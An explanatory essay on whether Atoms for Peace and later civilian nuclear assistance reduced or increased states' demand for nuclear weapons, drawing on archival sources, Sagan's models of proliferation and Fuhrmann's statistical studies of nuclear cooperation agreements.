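# Did Sharing Civilian Nuclear Technology Reduce or Increase States' Demand for Nuclear Weapons?

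## What was offered, and what counts as demand for the bomb?

On 8 December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers share the civilian uses of atomic energy with the rest of the world. The programme that followed was called Atoms for Peace. Over the next two decades the United States and other suppliers trained foreign scientists and sold reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Many supporters believed that governments that shared in the civilian benefits would want nuclear weapons less, a claim referred to below as the satisfaction premise. Critics feared that the same help would make it easier for those governments to build the bomb. The dispute now also interests people who want to offer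 governments a share of the benefits of artificial intelligence as an alternative to rival national programmes.

### The offer and the bargain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole American nuclear programme secret and in effect banned nuclear exports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower gave up that policy in favour of sharing civilian technology largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer civilian help of its own, and American officials feared a Soviet propaganda victory in the developing world.

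In his speech (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953), Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". He listed four aims, none of which concerned whether other countries would want the bomb: to encourage research into peaceful uses, to start shrinking the destructive power of the stockpiles, to show all peoples that the great powers put human aspirations before armaments, and to open a new channel for talks.

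Eisenhower also did not ask the recipients for any promise. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* describes a trade in which countries gained nuclear knowledge and agreed not to pursue weapons, but that trade took shape later and in steps. In August 1954 Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to permit exports to countries that promised not to use the supplied items for weapons. A government could keep that promise and still build a bomb with other material.

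The wider promise came with the NPT. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept theirs and agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties agreed never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear material. Article IV affirms their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. It does not specify which technologies the right covers, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), reads it as wide enough to include the plants that can make bomb material.

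The IAEA had by then been operating for more than a decade. Its statute required it to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody used its help for military purposes. It never became the fuel bank proposed in the speech, because suppliers mostly preferred to deal directly with their customers. They did so through nuclear cooperation agreements, under which one state may supply another with civilian nuclear technology, material or training.

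Early deliveries were small but reached many countries. A 1957 joint progress report by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American programme, counted 43 such agreements after about three years. Twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors, which are small, supply neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, and generate no electricity. A school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had graduated 162 students, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries. The president had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors, for use abroad.

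Power stations took longer. In early 1957 eight countries had agreements that covered power reactors, and American officials worried about overselling a technology whose costs were still uncertain. Funding grew with the projects. According to the Arms Control Association, India received more than $93 million in loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, three-quarters of it for the country's first power reactor.

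### Why the same plants serve both uses

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice either plutonium or uranium with a very high share of uranium-235. Producing this material is usually the hardest part of building a first weapon, and the same processes are also used for nuclear power stations.

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by turning the uranium into a gas and separating the lighter atoms from the slightly heavier ones. Modern plants do this by spinning the gas in thousands of centrifuges. Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, need fuel with about 4 per cent uranium-235. To reach that level, the plant has to remove about 825 of the 993 heavier atoms,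 which leaves 7 uranium-235 atoms in 175. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, or roughly 7 atoms in 8, so the plant has to remove only about 167 more.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in units of separative work. A plant has done roughly two-thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium by the time its product reaches 4 per cent uranium-235, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent. Most of the uranium that the United States allotted for foreign use in the 1950s was enriched to no more than 20 per cent. Officials classed it as not of "weapons quality", correctly, since nobody could build a practical bomb from it as delivered. But a recipient with its own enrichment plant could have brought the 20 per cent material to weapons grade with only about a tenth of the total work.

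Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons. To extract it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because used fuel is intensely radioactive. The plutonium can then be used in new reactor fuel or in the core of a bomb. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons are better suited to making plutonium for bombs. They can run on natural uranium, so the owner needs no enrichment plant, and many allow operators to remove fuel early, when its plutonium is best for weapons. The owner of a light-water reactor usually imports the fuel and has to shut the reactor down to unload it. But Miller notes that light-water reactors also produce plutonium that can be used in weapons.

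A physicist or chemist who has learned to run a research reactor or handle radioactive fuel has also learned many of the skills a weapons programme needs. Civilian work does not teach the rest, including how to design a weapon, precisely time the explosives that compress its core, and deliver it to a target.

American officials had understood this well before 1953. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a study of international control of atomic energy by a State Department committee and advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, described work on peaceful energy and work on bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If each country ran its own plants, its neighbours would have little more than its word that it was not preparing a weapon.

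The drafters considered inspection but rejected it as the sole safeguard. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to know the plant as well as its operators did and would spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith. The drafters doubted that able people would take the job. They also argued that one nation's suspicion of another, and the fear that follows, are "themselves strong incentives" to begin secret work. On this view, civilian programmes could create demand for the bomb in neighbouring countries, whatever their owners intended. The drafters proposed transferring the dangerous activities from nations to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States put to the United Nations that June.

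Eisenhower's plan left each country in control of its own nuclear programme. He said a "great virtue" of his proposal was that work could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. He did not mention safeguards by name, though a declassified American history in the National Security Archive describes the need for them as "at least implicit" in the speech. By 1957, the State Department and AEC recognised that their formal objective covered only the diversion of material supplied to other countries, while the new material that recipients would produce with the supplied equipment now posed an equal or larger problem.

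### What the sponsors expected in return

The 1957 progress report also lists the programme's objectives: to keep the United States in the lead in civilian atomic energy, speed its development in friendly countries, strengthen cohesion in the "free world", forestall Soviet success in the same field, secure access to foreign uranium, and prevent diversion. Only the last concerns the spread of weapons, and it is about guarding material, not making other governments want the bomb less.

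Propaganda was a major part of the offer. Song (2023) places the speech within Project Candor, a public-relations campaign meant to win support for a growing American arsenal. In 1957, the State Department and AEC judged that help with civilian energy had made the American position on nuclear weapons and testing more acceptable abroad. They called the effect substantial but admitted that they could not measure it.

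The United States also had a commercial interest in sharing nuclear technology. Eisenhower told the conference that adopted the IAEA's statute that his country did not seek "domination or control or profit". But a later progress report in the State Department's published records noted that American firms had "maintained their dominant position in the foreign market for research reactors".

In August 1954, CIA analysts assessed how other countries would react to the offer in a draft memorandum, *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954). They expected the gains to be mostly good will. They thought poorer countries would see participation as a mark of prestige and a sign that a powerful state was treating them as equals. They advised against tying reactors to political commitments in other fields, since most governments would not expect such conditions. They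 were relaxed about weapons because they thought the research reactors would advance military uses only "in an indirect and theoretical way". Their main security worry, similar to that of 1946, was that a reactor in Argentina but not in Brazil, or the reverse, might alarm the country without one.

The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) comes closest to a theory of other countries' demand. Senators were holding up ratification of the IAEA statute, partly on the grounds that it would enable third countries to develop atomic weapons. Lewis Strauss, the head of the AEC, went through their objections with Eisenhower. The recorded reply to this one was that "they will in any event", and that the treaty at least provided for inspection. This is close to the opposite of the satisfaction premise. On this view, weapons would spread anyway, and the offer was valuable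 because it would let inspectors see into foreign programmes.

The hope of reducing demand for the bomb was therefore at most one of several motives for Atoms for Peace, and the officials who ran the programme rarely stated it. It would be unfair to call the programme a failure merely because some recipients still wanted the bomb. Whether civilian benefits reduced that demand is a separate question that can be asked of any programme that supplied them.

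### Wanting the bomb and being able to build it

Demand here means how much a state's leaders want nuclear weapons, and capacity means how able they are to build them. Because a decision to start a weapons programme depends on both, it is hard to infer demand from what states do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values having the bomb at 5 and puts the burden of a weapons programme, in money, danger and lost friends, at 6. It does not start one. Foreign training and a research reactor then reduce the burden to 4, while the civilian benefits reduce the value its leaders place on the bomb to 4.5. The government now starts a programme although its leaders want the bomb less than before. The satisfaction premise would be true of this country, but an observer who counted weapons programmes would conclude that it was false. A fuller account is needed of how help might affect the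 value of the bomb, the burden of a programme and the penalties for getting caught.

Political scientists mostly work from datasets that place each country, year by year, at one of a few stages. Exploration means that a government has considered a weapon, for instance by commissioning studies. Pursuit means that it has taken major steps towards one, and acquisition means that it has one. Miller counts pursuit and acquisition as proliferation. Because these stages record acts, the data don't distinguish leaders who want a bomb but fear what an ally would do from leaders who have never considered one. Exploration comes closest to measuring desire, but it is also the easiest stage to hide, and researchers may learn of it only when archives open decades later.

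People at the time judged India's nuclear intentions differently. In January 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. Later that year he turned down a standard research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "onerous". According to the Arms Control Association's history, American officials never suspected him of trying to produce weapons. Yet in September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, predicted that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making nuclear weapons once it had some plutonium. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but that test shows only what India could do by then and does not establish what Bhabha, who had died in 1966, wanted in 1955.

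Two further terms describe states that stop short of a bomb. Nuclear latency is the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. It depends on plants, material and trained people, much of which inspectors can see. Hedging is keeping that option open on purpose. It is harder to detect, because a hedging government has good reason to describe its plants as purely civilian.

Japan is the standard hard case, with one of the world's largest civilian nuclear programmes and no weapons programme. It has built both enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. But it joined the NPT in 1976 and accepts IAEA inspection throughout its programme, and its public has been deeply hostile to nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 1950s American officials took credit for turning Japanese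 opinion in favour of civilian atomic energy, but Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* recounts that they found they could not control the pace or direction of Japan's nuclear ambitions. The 1957 progress report listed Japan and India among the countries reluctant to depend too closely on the United States.

A wish for that kind of independence fits a country that imports nearly all its oil and gas and wants a secure fuel supply, but it fits equally well with hedging, or keeping the option to build a bomb. In the late 1960s Japanese officials commissioned private studies of whether the country could and should build a bomb, which concluded that it should not. Someone coding a dataset has to decide whether to count those studies as exploration of a weapons program or as research before joining a treaty. And if Japan's leaders have wanted the bomb very little, civilian benefits may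 not be the reason. The United States has promised to defend Japan throughout, which reduces Japan's need for a weapon whether or not it has reactors.

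## How could civilian help lower or raise that demand?

Whether civilian benefits reduce demand for nuclear weapons depends on why leaders want the weapons, since an alliance can meet needs that a reactor cannot.

### What leaders want from a bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares three models of why states seek the bomb. Most policymakers took one of them, the security model, for granted. According to this model, a state seeks the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way, such as by allying with a nuclear power. Each state that gets the bomb then alarms another state. On this account, China built its bomb in response to American nuclear threats, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India.

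Sagan thought the evidence for this was weaker than it looked, because leaders who build a bomb have every reason to say the national interest required it, and a historian who already knows the outcome can usually find an earlier threat. In his domestic-politics model, Sagan looks at who gains inside the country, such as laboratory and reactor officials, parts of the armed forces, or politicians in need of votes. India, for example, did not test a device until 1974, ten years after China's first test. By then, support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had fallen to a record low after a recession and riots. She made the decision with a small circle of advisers and scientists, and the defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion. Her public support rose by a third within a month. Sagan concedes that this does not prove she acted for domestic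 reasons, but he thinks it is better evidence about the timing than the security model offers.

In the norms model, a bomb symbolizes the kind of state its owner wants to be, much like a national airline or an Olympic team. Sagan's main example is France. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. The French government began secret weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is the usual explanation for the French bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, which is said to have convinced Paris that it needed its own deterrent. West Germany, Italy and several other countries also faced the Soviet army and did not build a bomb.

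*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of historical cases, defends the security model. It concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. If that is right, offering civilian technology is unlikely to reduce demand for weapons, because security is the motive that reactors are least able to satisfy.

### What electricity and isotopes could replace

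The satisfaction premise holds only if civilian help gives the leaders who decide on nuclear weapons enough of something they would otherwise want the bomb for. Medical isotopes, for example, can save many lives without changing how a cabinet views a neighboring country's army.

Isotopes and electricity will not deter an invasion. A power station can reduce a country's dependence on imported oil, which governments also describe as security, but the security model is about military threats. Civilian help may, however, come from a country that also offers protection. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann (2008) argues that suppliers use nuclear trade to strengthen alliances and to court countries that share an enemy with them. If such a recipient does not seek nuclear weapons, an observer may credit the reactors when the alliance was the reason.

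Domestic motives look easier to satisfy. Sagan suggests offering scientists and officers other work and other sources of prestige, so that they have less reason to back a weapons programme. But his example is American help for Russian laboratories with *non-nuclear* research, whereas Atoms for Peace paid for nuclear research and so enlarged the establishment that Sagan lists among the bomb's likely supporters. Whether these establishments lobbied for weapons is a historical question. In principle the effect could go either way, since a laboratory with a secure civilian budget has less need of a military one, but a laboratory whose power stations have disappointed the government may turn to weapons work.

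Civilian institutions might also strengthen domestic opposition to building a bomb. Sagan argues that the NPT gives officials in foreign and defence ministries careers that depend on the treaty's survival. The IAEA likewise gives part of a country's nuclear administration a reason to stop unregulated work. These interests would make a government less inclined to build a bomb even if its members placed little value on nuclear electricity.

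Prestige is perhaps the motive for wanting a bomb that civilian help could best satisfy, and CIA analysts had expected it to attract poorer countries to the offer. A reactor might bring a new government prestige much as a national airline does. But it reduces demand for the bomb only if leaders and their audiences see it as an alternative. In France, civilian work was instead a step towards the standing that weapons were also meant to provide. French planners in 1951 justified atomic investment as a way to keep France "an important country" in ten years' time, and their successors built weapons for much the same reason.

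Sagan believes the NPT later changed what counted as prestigious, so that by the 1990s a state could gain more prestige by joining the treaty than by joining the nuclear club. On this reading the norm lowered demand, and the technology that came with it was at most an added incentive. He proposed substitutes for nuclear weapons that offered far more than a research reactor would, such as permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stayed non-nuclear under the treaty.

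A condition like that works partly without reducing demand. A government that accepts a benefit in return for a promise may want the bomb as much as ever and keep its word only to avoid losing the benefit. The satisfaction premise in its strict form needs no such condition, because a satisfied government would have less desire to break the promise.

### How help could tempt

The opposite argument, the "technological momentum" hypothesis, is that as a large technical project grows, engineers solve one problem after another, each for a respectable reason, and a country can come close to a weapon before any minister has formally decided to build one. Fuhrmann traces this hypothesis to several writers from the 1960s and 1970s, including Lawrence Scheinman, who published a history of French atomic policy in 1965. Sagan cites the same history for the view that French leaders sought prestige. The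 two readings are compatible, since momentum can explain how France came to have the option of building a weapon, and prestige can explain why it chose to build one.

The American strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter worried about how nuclear exports affected recipients. Fuhrmann quotes a 1978 Wohlstetter passage on countries that "drift toward a military capability" without meaning to, because the civilian programme they choose eventually leaves them days away from having material for explosives.

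The physicist John Holdren made a slightly different argument in 1983. He called the spread of nuclear power an "attractive nuisance", the legal term for a hazard, such as an unfenced pool, that draws people in. In a passage that Miller quotes, he argued that a country with a power programme might build weapons under a provocation too mild to justify starting from scratch. The drifting country may have had no reason to want a bomb at the start, whereas Holdren's country already has some reason, and its power programme makes that reason easier to act on.

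Most earlier work on civilian aid treated it as adding to a state's *opportunity* to build weapons. Fuhrmann claimed that it also adds to a state's *willingness* to start, and he included help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. A summary of his later article, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), says that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He went on to test these claims statistically. He claimed only that recipients were more likely to seek a bomb, so his claim is consistent with Germany and Japan not seeking one.

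A government's "willingness" to start a weapons programme may rise because it now wants the bomb more, or because the bomb has become easier to get. For the first meaning, Fuhrmann cites Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1954 that once he saw how to develop the weapon, "one had to at least make the thing". The remark is good evidence that technical problems attract scientists, but weaker evidence about governments, since Oppenheimer had worked for one that already wanted the bomb.

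Fuhrmann's two country examples can also be read in more than one way. He quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who judged that India received Canadian and American help before it showed a strong interest in nuclear explosives. But Homi Bhabha enquired about nuclear explosions in January 1955, when the help had barely begun. South Africa fits Fuhrmann's argument better. The United States trained its nuclear engineers, and South African policymakers later attributed the weapons programme to a "technological can-do mentality". They also cited Cuban troops in Angola, but those troops arrived in October 1975, and Sagan notes that the prime minister had approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974. The timing counts against the Cuban explanation, though it does not rule out other fears as a motive.

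The practical link through skills learned in civilian work is easier to establish. According to one estimate Fuhrmann cites, the Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists. It also finished a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965, about two decades before North Korea built the facility there that produced plutonium for its first bomb.

The main objection is that a government set on a bomb has better ways to get one than through civilian nuclear power. Miller cites work by the physicist Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest skills could build its own centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. If a small secret plant is cheaper than going through power stations, the stations save the government little. The objection is weaker for training, because a trained engineer is useful on either route.

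### How dependence could restrain

Civilian help may also give the supplier leverage over the recipient. The political scientist George Quester wrote in 1977 that many countries would go along with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as long as this seemed necessary to keep receiving American nuclear imports. In 2010 Steven Miller and Scott Sagan made a related argument that managers of successful nuclear power companies have reason to favour cooperation with nonproliferation rules because they want access to foreign technology, capital and regulators. If so, the officials who are potential lobbyists for the bomb in Sagan's domestic-politics model would instead lobby for restraint, at least where the industry is doing well.

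Nicholas Miller, who quotes both passages, reports that 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes in 2017, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require safeguards and peaceful use when they export. A country that broke the rules would therefore have had few places to buy fuel.

The leverage effect works only if the recipient values the supply and cannot easily replace it. The supplier must also be willing to cut it off, which is awkward if, as Fuhrmann argues, the supplier was using the trade to keep an ally. The threat also applies only to what has not yet been delivered. Fuhrmann counts agreements cumulatively in his data because a supplier cannot take back technology and knowledge once it has provided them. A supplier can stop next year's fuel, but the chemists it has trained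 will still know how to handle plutonium. The training and research reactors of the first years of Atoms for Peace therefore gave recipients lasting skills and suppliers little leverage.

Suppliers also have to find out that a recipient is cheating. Miller argues that a power programme makes this more likely, because its regular foreign purchases give intelligence agencies chances to gather information, its large buildings can be watched, and it is usually under IAEA safeguards. A government that hides its whole nuclear effort may be more likely to escape detection. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on the foreign supply of a sizeable reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a rudimentary bomb when its programme was dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War.

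Holdren, by contrast, expected a power programme to make a weapons effort harder to detect, because it gives an innocent explanation for purchases that would otherwise look military. Miller accepts that such cover could help a country finish a bomb but does not think it makes a country more likely to start one. That seems too generous to civilian help, since a government that plans ahead would consider the cover when deciding whether to start. Civilian help could make a secret programme easier or harder to hide, depending on how closely suppliers and inspectors look.

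### A worked example

These effects can be put into one inequality. Suppose a government starts a weapons programme if

pB > C + qL

Here B is the value a government's leaders place on having the bomb, and p is the chance that a programme succeeds. C is the cost of the programme, q is the chance that others discover the programme, and L is what the government loses if they do. Dividing both sides by p shows that the government starts a programme when B exceeds (C + qL)/p. All the numbers below are invented.

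| Situation | p | C | q | L | Starts if B is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian help | 0.3 | 35 | 0.2 | 10 | about 123 |
| Help that only makes a bomb cheaper and likelier to succeed | 0.5 | 25 | 0.2 | 10 | 54 |
| The same help, with closer scrutiny and some dependence | 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 40 | 82 |
| The same help and scrutiny, with heavy dependence | 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 100 | 130 |

Without help, the cost and the expected penalty add up to 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 37, and dividing by 0.3 gives a threshold of about 123. Temptation alone would lower the threshold to 54. Scrutiny and some dependence raise it to 82, which is still well below 123, so this package of help produces more weapons programmes than no help. With L at 100, the threshold rises to 130 and the same help produces fewer programmes. Help makes no difference when L is about 92. The model doesn't show which side of that value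 real countries fall on, so whether help encourages or discourages weapons programmes is an empirical question.

Help also changes only some governments' decisions. A government that values the bomb at 20 stays out in all four rows, and one that values it at 200 starts a programme in all four. Moving from the first row to the third changes the decision only for governments whose B lies between 82 and 123. These governments already have a strong motive, but not one strong enough to justify the full cost of an unaided programme. A supplier could therefore provide research reactors to dozens of countries with little reason to want a bomb, see no ill effects, and still be wrong to conclude that the next sale, to a country with a dangerous neighbour, is safe.

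These comparisons hold B fixed, so they show no change in demand. The satisfaction premise concerns only B. A government that values the bomb at 100 does not start a weapons programme without help. In the third row it does start one, unless the civilian benefits reduce its B by at least 18. B can also rise. A civilian programme may give influence to people who want a weapon, or, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned, one country's plants may frighten its neighbour.

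A government that values the bomb at 125 would have started a programme without help, but heavy dependence on foreign fuel stops it. To outsiders it looks satisfied without the bomb. If it later finds a second supplier or builds its own enrichment plant, and L falls back to 40, it starts a programme even though its desire for the bomb hasn't changed.

The inequality treats a government as one person with one B, which is inconsistent with the domestic-politics model. It also assumes that somebody makes a decision, whereas the Wohlstetter argument is about countries that approach a bomb without deciding to. The inequality can still describe that drift if C means the remaining cost. Each civilian plant then lowers C a little further, and a government that would have refused to bear the full cost in a single year may accept the remainder fifteen years later.

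## Did states that received more help start more weapons programmes?

In his 2008 doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared countries that had signed many agreements to receive civilian nuclear help with countries that had signed few, and looked at which of them went on to start weapons programmes. He concluded that help raised the risk of a country starting one. He developed the work into a 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, and a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, which reached the same conclusion.

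### How he made the comparison

In the dissertation, Fuhrmann treated each country in each year from 1950 to 2000 as one observation and recorded whether the country began a weapons programme that year. Once a country had begun one, he dropped its later years from the data.

He ran each analysis on two lists of starting dates compiled by other political scientists, one by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and one by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007). Both lists include the same twelve countries that started programmes after 1950. Singh and Way add Libya, while Jo and Gartzke add Romania and Taiwan. Some of the dates also differ. Singh and Way have Iraq starting in 1982 and Iran in 1985, while Jo and Gartzke have them starting in 1973 and 1974. A later date gives a country more time to collect agreements before it counts as a starter.

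To measure help, Fuhrmann began with James Keeley's list of more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements. He used the texts and other sources to establish who was supplying whom, and kept only the agreements that allowed an exchange of technology, materials or knowledge. He then gave each country a running total of agreements, so one from 1955 still counts in 1985.

Comparing these totals alone would mislead, since a rich country may sign many agreements for reasons unrelated to weapons. Fuhrmann therefore added the variables that Singh and Way had assembled for their study of why states seek nuclear weapons. Two of them measure danger: whether a country has a lasting rivalry with another state, and its average number of military disputes a year over the past five years. Another is whether a nuclear-armed great power has promised to defend it. Wealth is measured by income per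 head, and industrial capacity by whether a country both makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. The remaining variables cover democracy and openness to trade.

He fitted all this with a Cox model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. Whenever a state starts a programme, the model compares it with every state that has not yet started by that year:

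chance that the starter is state i = e^(b × Nᵢ + other factors) ÷ (the same expression, summed over all states that have not yet started)

N is a state's running total of agreements, and b measures the effect of one more agreement. The best estimate of b is the value that makes the actual starters most probable. Each comparison is within a single year, so the worldwide growth in agreements over the decades cannot produce an effect by itself.

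### How much difference an agreement made

With Singh and Way's dates and controls, b was 0.106. Since e^0.106 is about 1.11, each additional agreement raised the risk that a country would start a programme in a given year by about 11 per cent. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figure was 12 per cent.

Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when Singh and Way date the start of its programme. Fuhrmann says the eight additional agreements made its risk of starting one 88 per cent higher in 1978 than in 1968, adding 11 per cent for each agreement. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so he understated the increase, which should be about 130 per cent.

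The risk of starting a weapons programme was small. Singh and Way's list has thirteen starts after 1950, and Fuhrmann's simplest model covers 6,868 country-years. The average country therefore had about a 1 in 530 chance of starting a programme in any one year, or just under 2 per cent over ten years. Eight more agreements would raise the ten-year risk to a little over 4 per cent.

Fuhrmann also gives the estimated change in risk for the other variables, for starting a programme and for getting a first bomb:

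| Change | Starting (Singh and Way dates) | Starting (Jo and Gartzke dates) | First bomb (Singh and Way dates) | First bomb (Jo and Gartzke dates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more agreement | +11% | +12% | +12% | +8% |
| One more military dispute a year | +51% | +31% | +76% | +54% |
| A lasting rivalry | +868% | +751% | +900% | +1,200% |
| Passing the industrial threshold | +325% | +236% | +16,200% | +7,500% |

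A lasting rivalry raised the risk of starting a weapons programme about as much as 21 agreements did, which fits the view that security is the main reason states want the bomb. An alliance with a nuclear power made no statistically significant difference to that risk. It was associated with an 86 per cent lower risk of getting a bomb, but only when the analysis used Jo and Gartzke's dates. Fuhrmann suggests that protected states may explore building a weapon and then give up, either because the ally presses them or because they lack the technology.

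His results for the NPT are also mixed. With Singh and Way's dates, countries that had signed the treaty had roughly a 90 per cent lower risk of starting a programme, but with the other dates the difference was too small to tell from chance. He could not estimate the treaty's effect on acquisition because no state had acquired a bomb while it was a member. In a separate analysis of who received help, he found that members were less likely than other countries to get civilian technology. If that is right, greater access to such technology is unlikely to explain members' restraint.

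### How firm the estimates are

Thirteen starts is very little data. Fuhrmann's main model has twelve explanatory variables, or about one start per variable, whereas a common rule of thumb is ten. The model also covers only 5,597 country-years because some countries lack data on wealth or trade, so it may exclude some of the thirteen starts.

The 0.106 estimate has a standard error of 0.054, which gives a 95 per cent range for one more agreement that runs from no effect to an increase of about 24 per cent. The direction of the effect looks steadier than its size, because the estimate was positive and significant at the 10 per cent level or better in every version of the model that Fuhrmann ran, with both sets of dates.

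Fuhrmann's estimate that one more agreement raised the risk of starting a weapons programme by 11 per cent depends heavily on his controls. Without them, the increase was only 1.7 per cent, probably because rich countries sign many agreements but rarely start weapons programmes, which hides some of the effect unless the model holds wealth constant. That is a sensible reason to include controls, but it means that most of the 11 per cent comes from how the model adjusts for wealth, danger and industry.

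The estimates for acquiring weapons are less reliable because, by Singh and Way's dates, only seven countries got a first bomb between 1950 and 2000: Britain, France, China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and India. One estimate, that industry raises the risk of acquiring a bomb by 16,200 per cent, mostly reflects how few countries below the industrial threshold have built one. Singh and Way's estimate for the same variable was 2,340 per cent.

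Fuhrmann also estimated the acquisition model on all countries without a bomb, including those with no weapons programme. If help led more countries to start programmes, some would eventually succeed, so help would appear to raise the chance of acquisition even if it did not make programmes more likely to succeed. Testing whether help improves a programme's chance of success would require comparing only countries that already had one.

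### Help followed by danger

In the models above, each additional agreement multiplies a country's risk of starting a weapons programme by 1.11, whether or not the country is under threat. The same help therefore adds far more risk to a country under threat, because its risk is higher to begin with. If a country at peace with its neighbours has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year, eight more agreements raise that to about 0.23 per cent. A country that differs only in having a lasting rival begins at 0.97 per cent, and the same agreements raise that to about 2.3 per cent.

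In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann makes a stronger claim, that help raises the risk especially in countries that also face security threats. This would mean that the multiplier itself is larger where there is danger. The usual way to test such a claim is with an interaction term, which is the product of two variables:

b₁ × agreements + b₂ × disputes + b₃ × (agreements × disputes)

One more agreement then adds b₁ + b₃ × disputes to the exponent. If b₃ is positive, an agreement has a larger effect on a country with two disputes a year than on a country with none. If b₁ is also close to zero, an agreement has almost no effect on a country with no disputes. The dissertation's models did not include the b₃ term, so their 11 per cent is an average over safe and threatened countries.

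According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann concluded in *Atomic Assistance* that countries that received more help were on average more likely to seek and acquire the bomb, especially if an international crisis followed.

With the invented numbers used earlier, leaders start a programme once they value the bomb at 123 if their country has had no help, or at 82 if it has. Suppose they value it at 20 in calm years and a war raises that to 90. They will start a programme only if the country has already received help. The war creates the demand, but the earlier help determines whether the government acts on it. A supplier that considers only a country's situation on the day of the sale will miss this risk, because the country keeps the training even if its situation changes.

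Iran is one of the book's main cases, but whether it fits the argument depends on when its weapons programme began. The United States helped Iran's civilian programme from 1957 to 1979, and in the 1960s supplied a research reactor fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Singh and Way date the start of Iran's weapons programme to 1985, which fits the argument. But Jo and Gartzke record an earlier programme under the shah, from 1974 to 1978, which began before the war, while American help was still arriving.

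### Which kinds of help count

In the 2009 article, Fuhrmann repeats the claim that even training and research reactors raise the risk. This matters a great deal for Atoms for Peace, which consisted largely of such help in its first years.

The dissertation's evidence for this is indirect. An agreement to train physicists and an agreement to build a power station each add one to a country's total, so the 11 per cent is an average over every kind of help. Fuhrmann checked whether a few very dangerous transfers accounted for the whole effect by adding a separate variable for them. With Singh and Way's dates, the estimate of b fell only from 0.092 to 0.084, so the remaining agreements seem to matter as a group. Banning the most dangerous exports may therefore not be enough, but the result does not show whether training alone would raise the risk.

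The variable for dangerous transfers came from another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig. He defined sensitive nuclear assistance as help designing or building a weapon, the transfer of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries had received it since 1950. Kroenig found that they were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and that ordinary civilian help did not have this effect.

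Fuhrmann's results agree with the first of these findings. In his models, a country that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to get a first bomb in a given year using Singh and Way's dates, and five to six times as likely using Jo and Gartzke's. The effect of sensitive assistance on starting a programme was large in one model, but it was not statistically significant with the other set of dates or with fewer controls.

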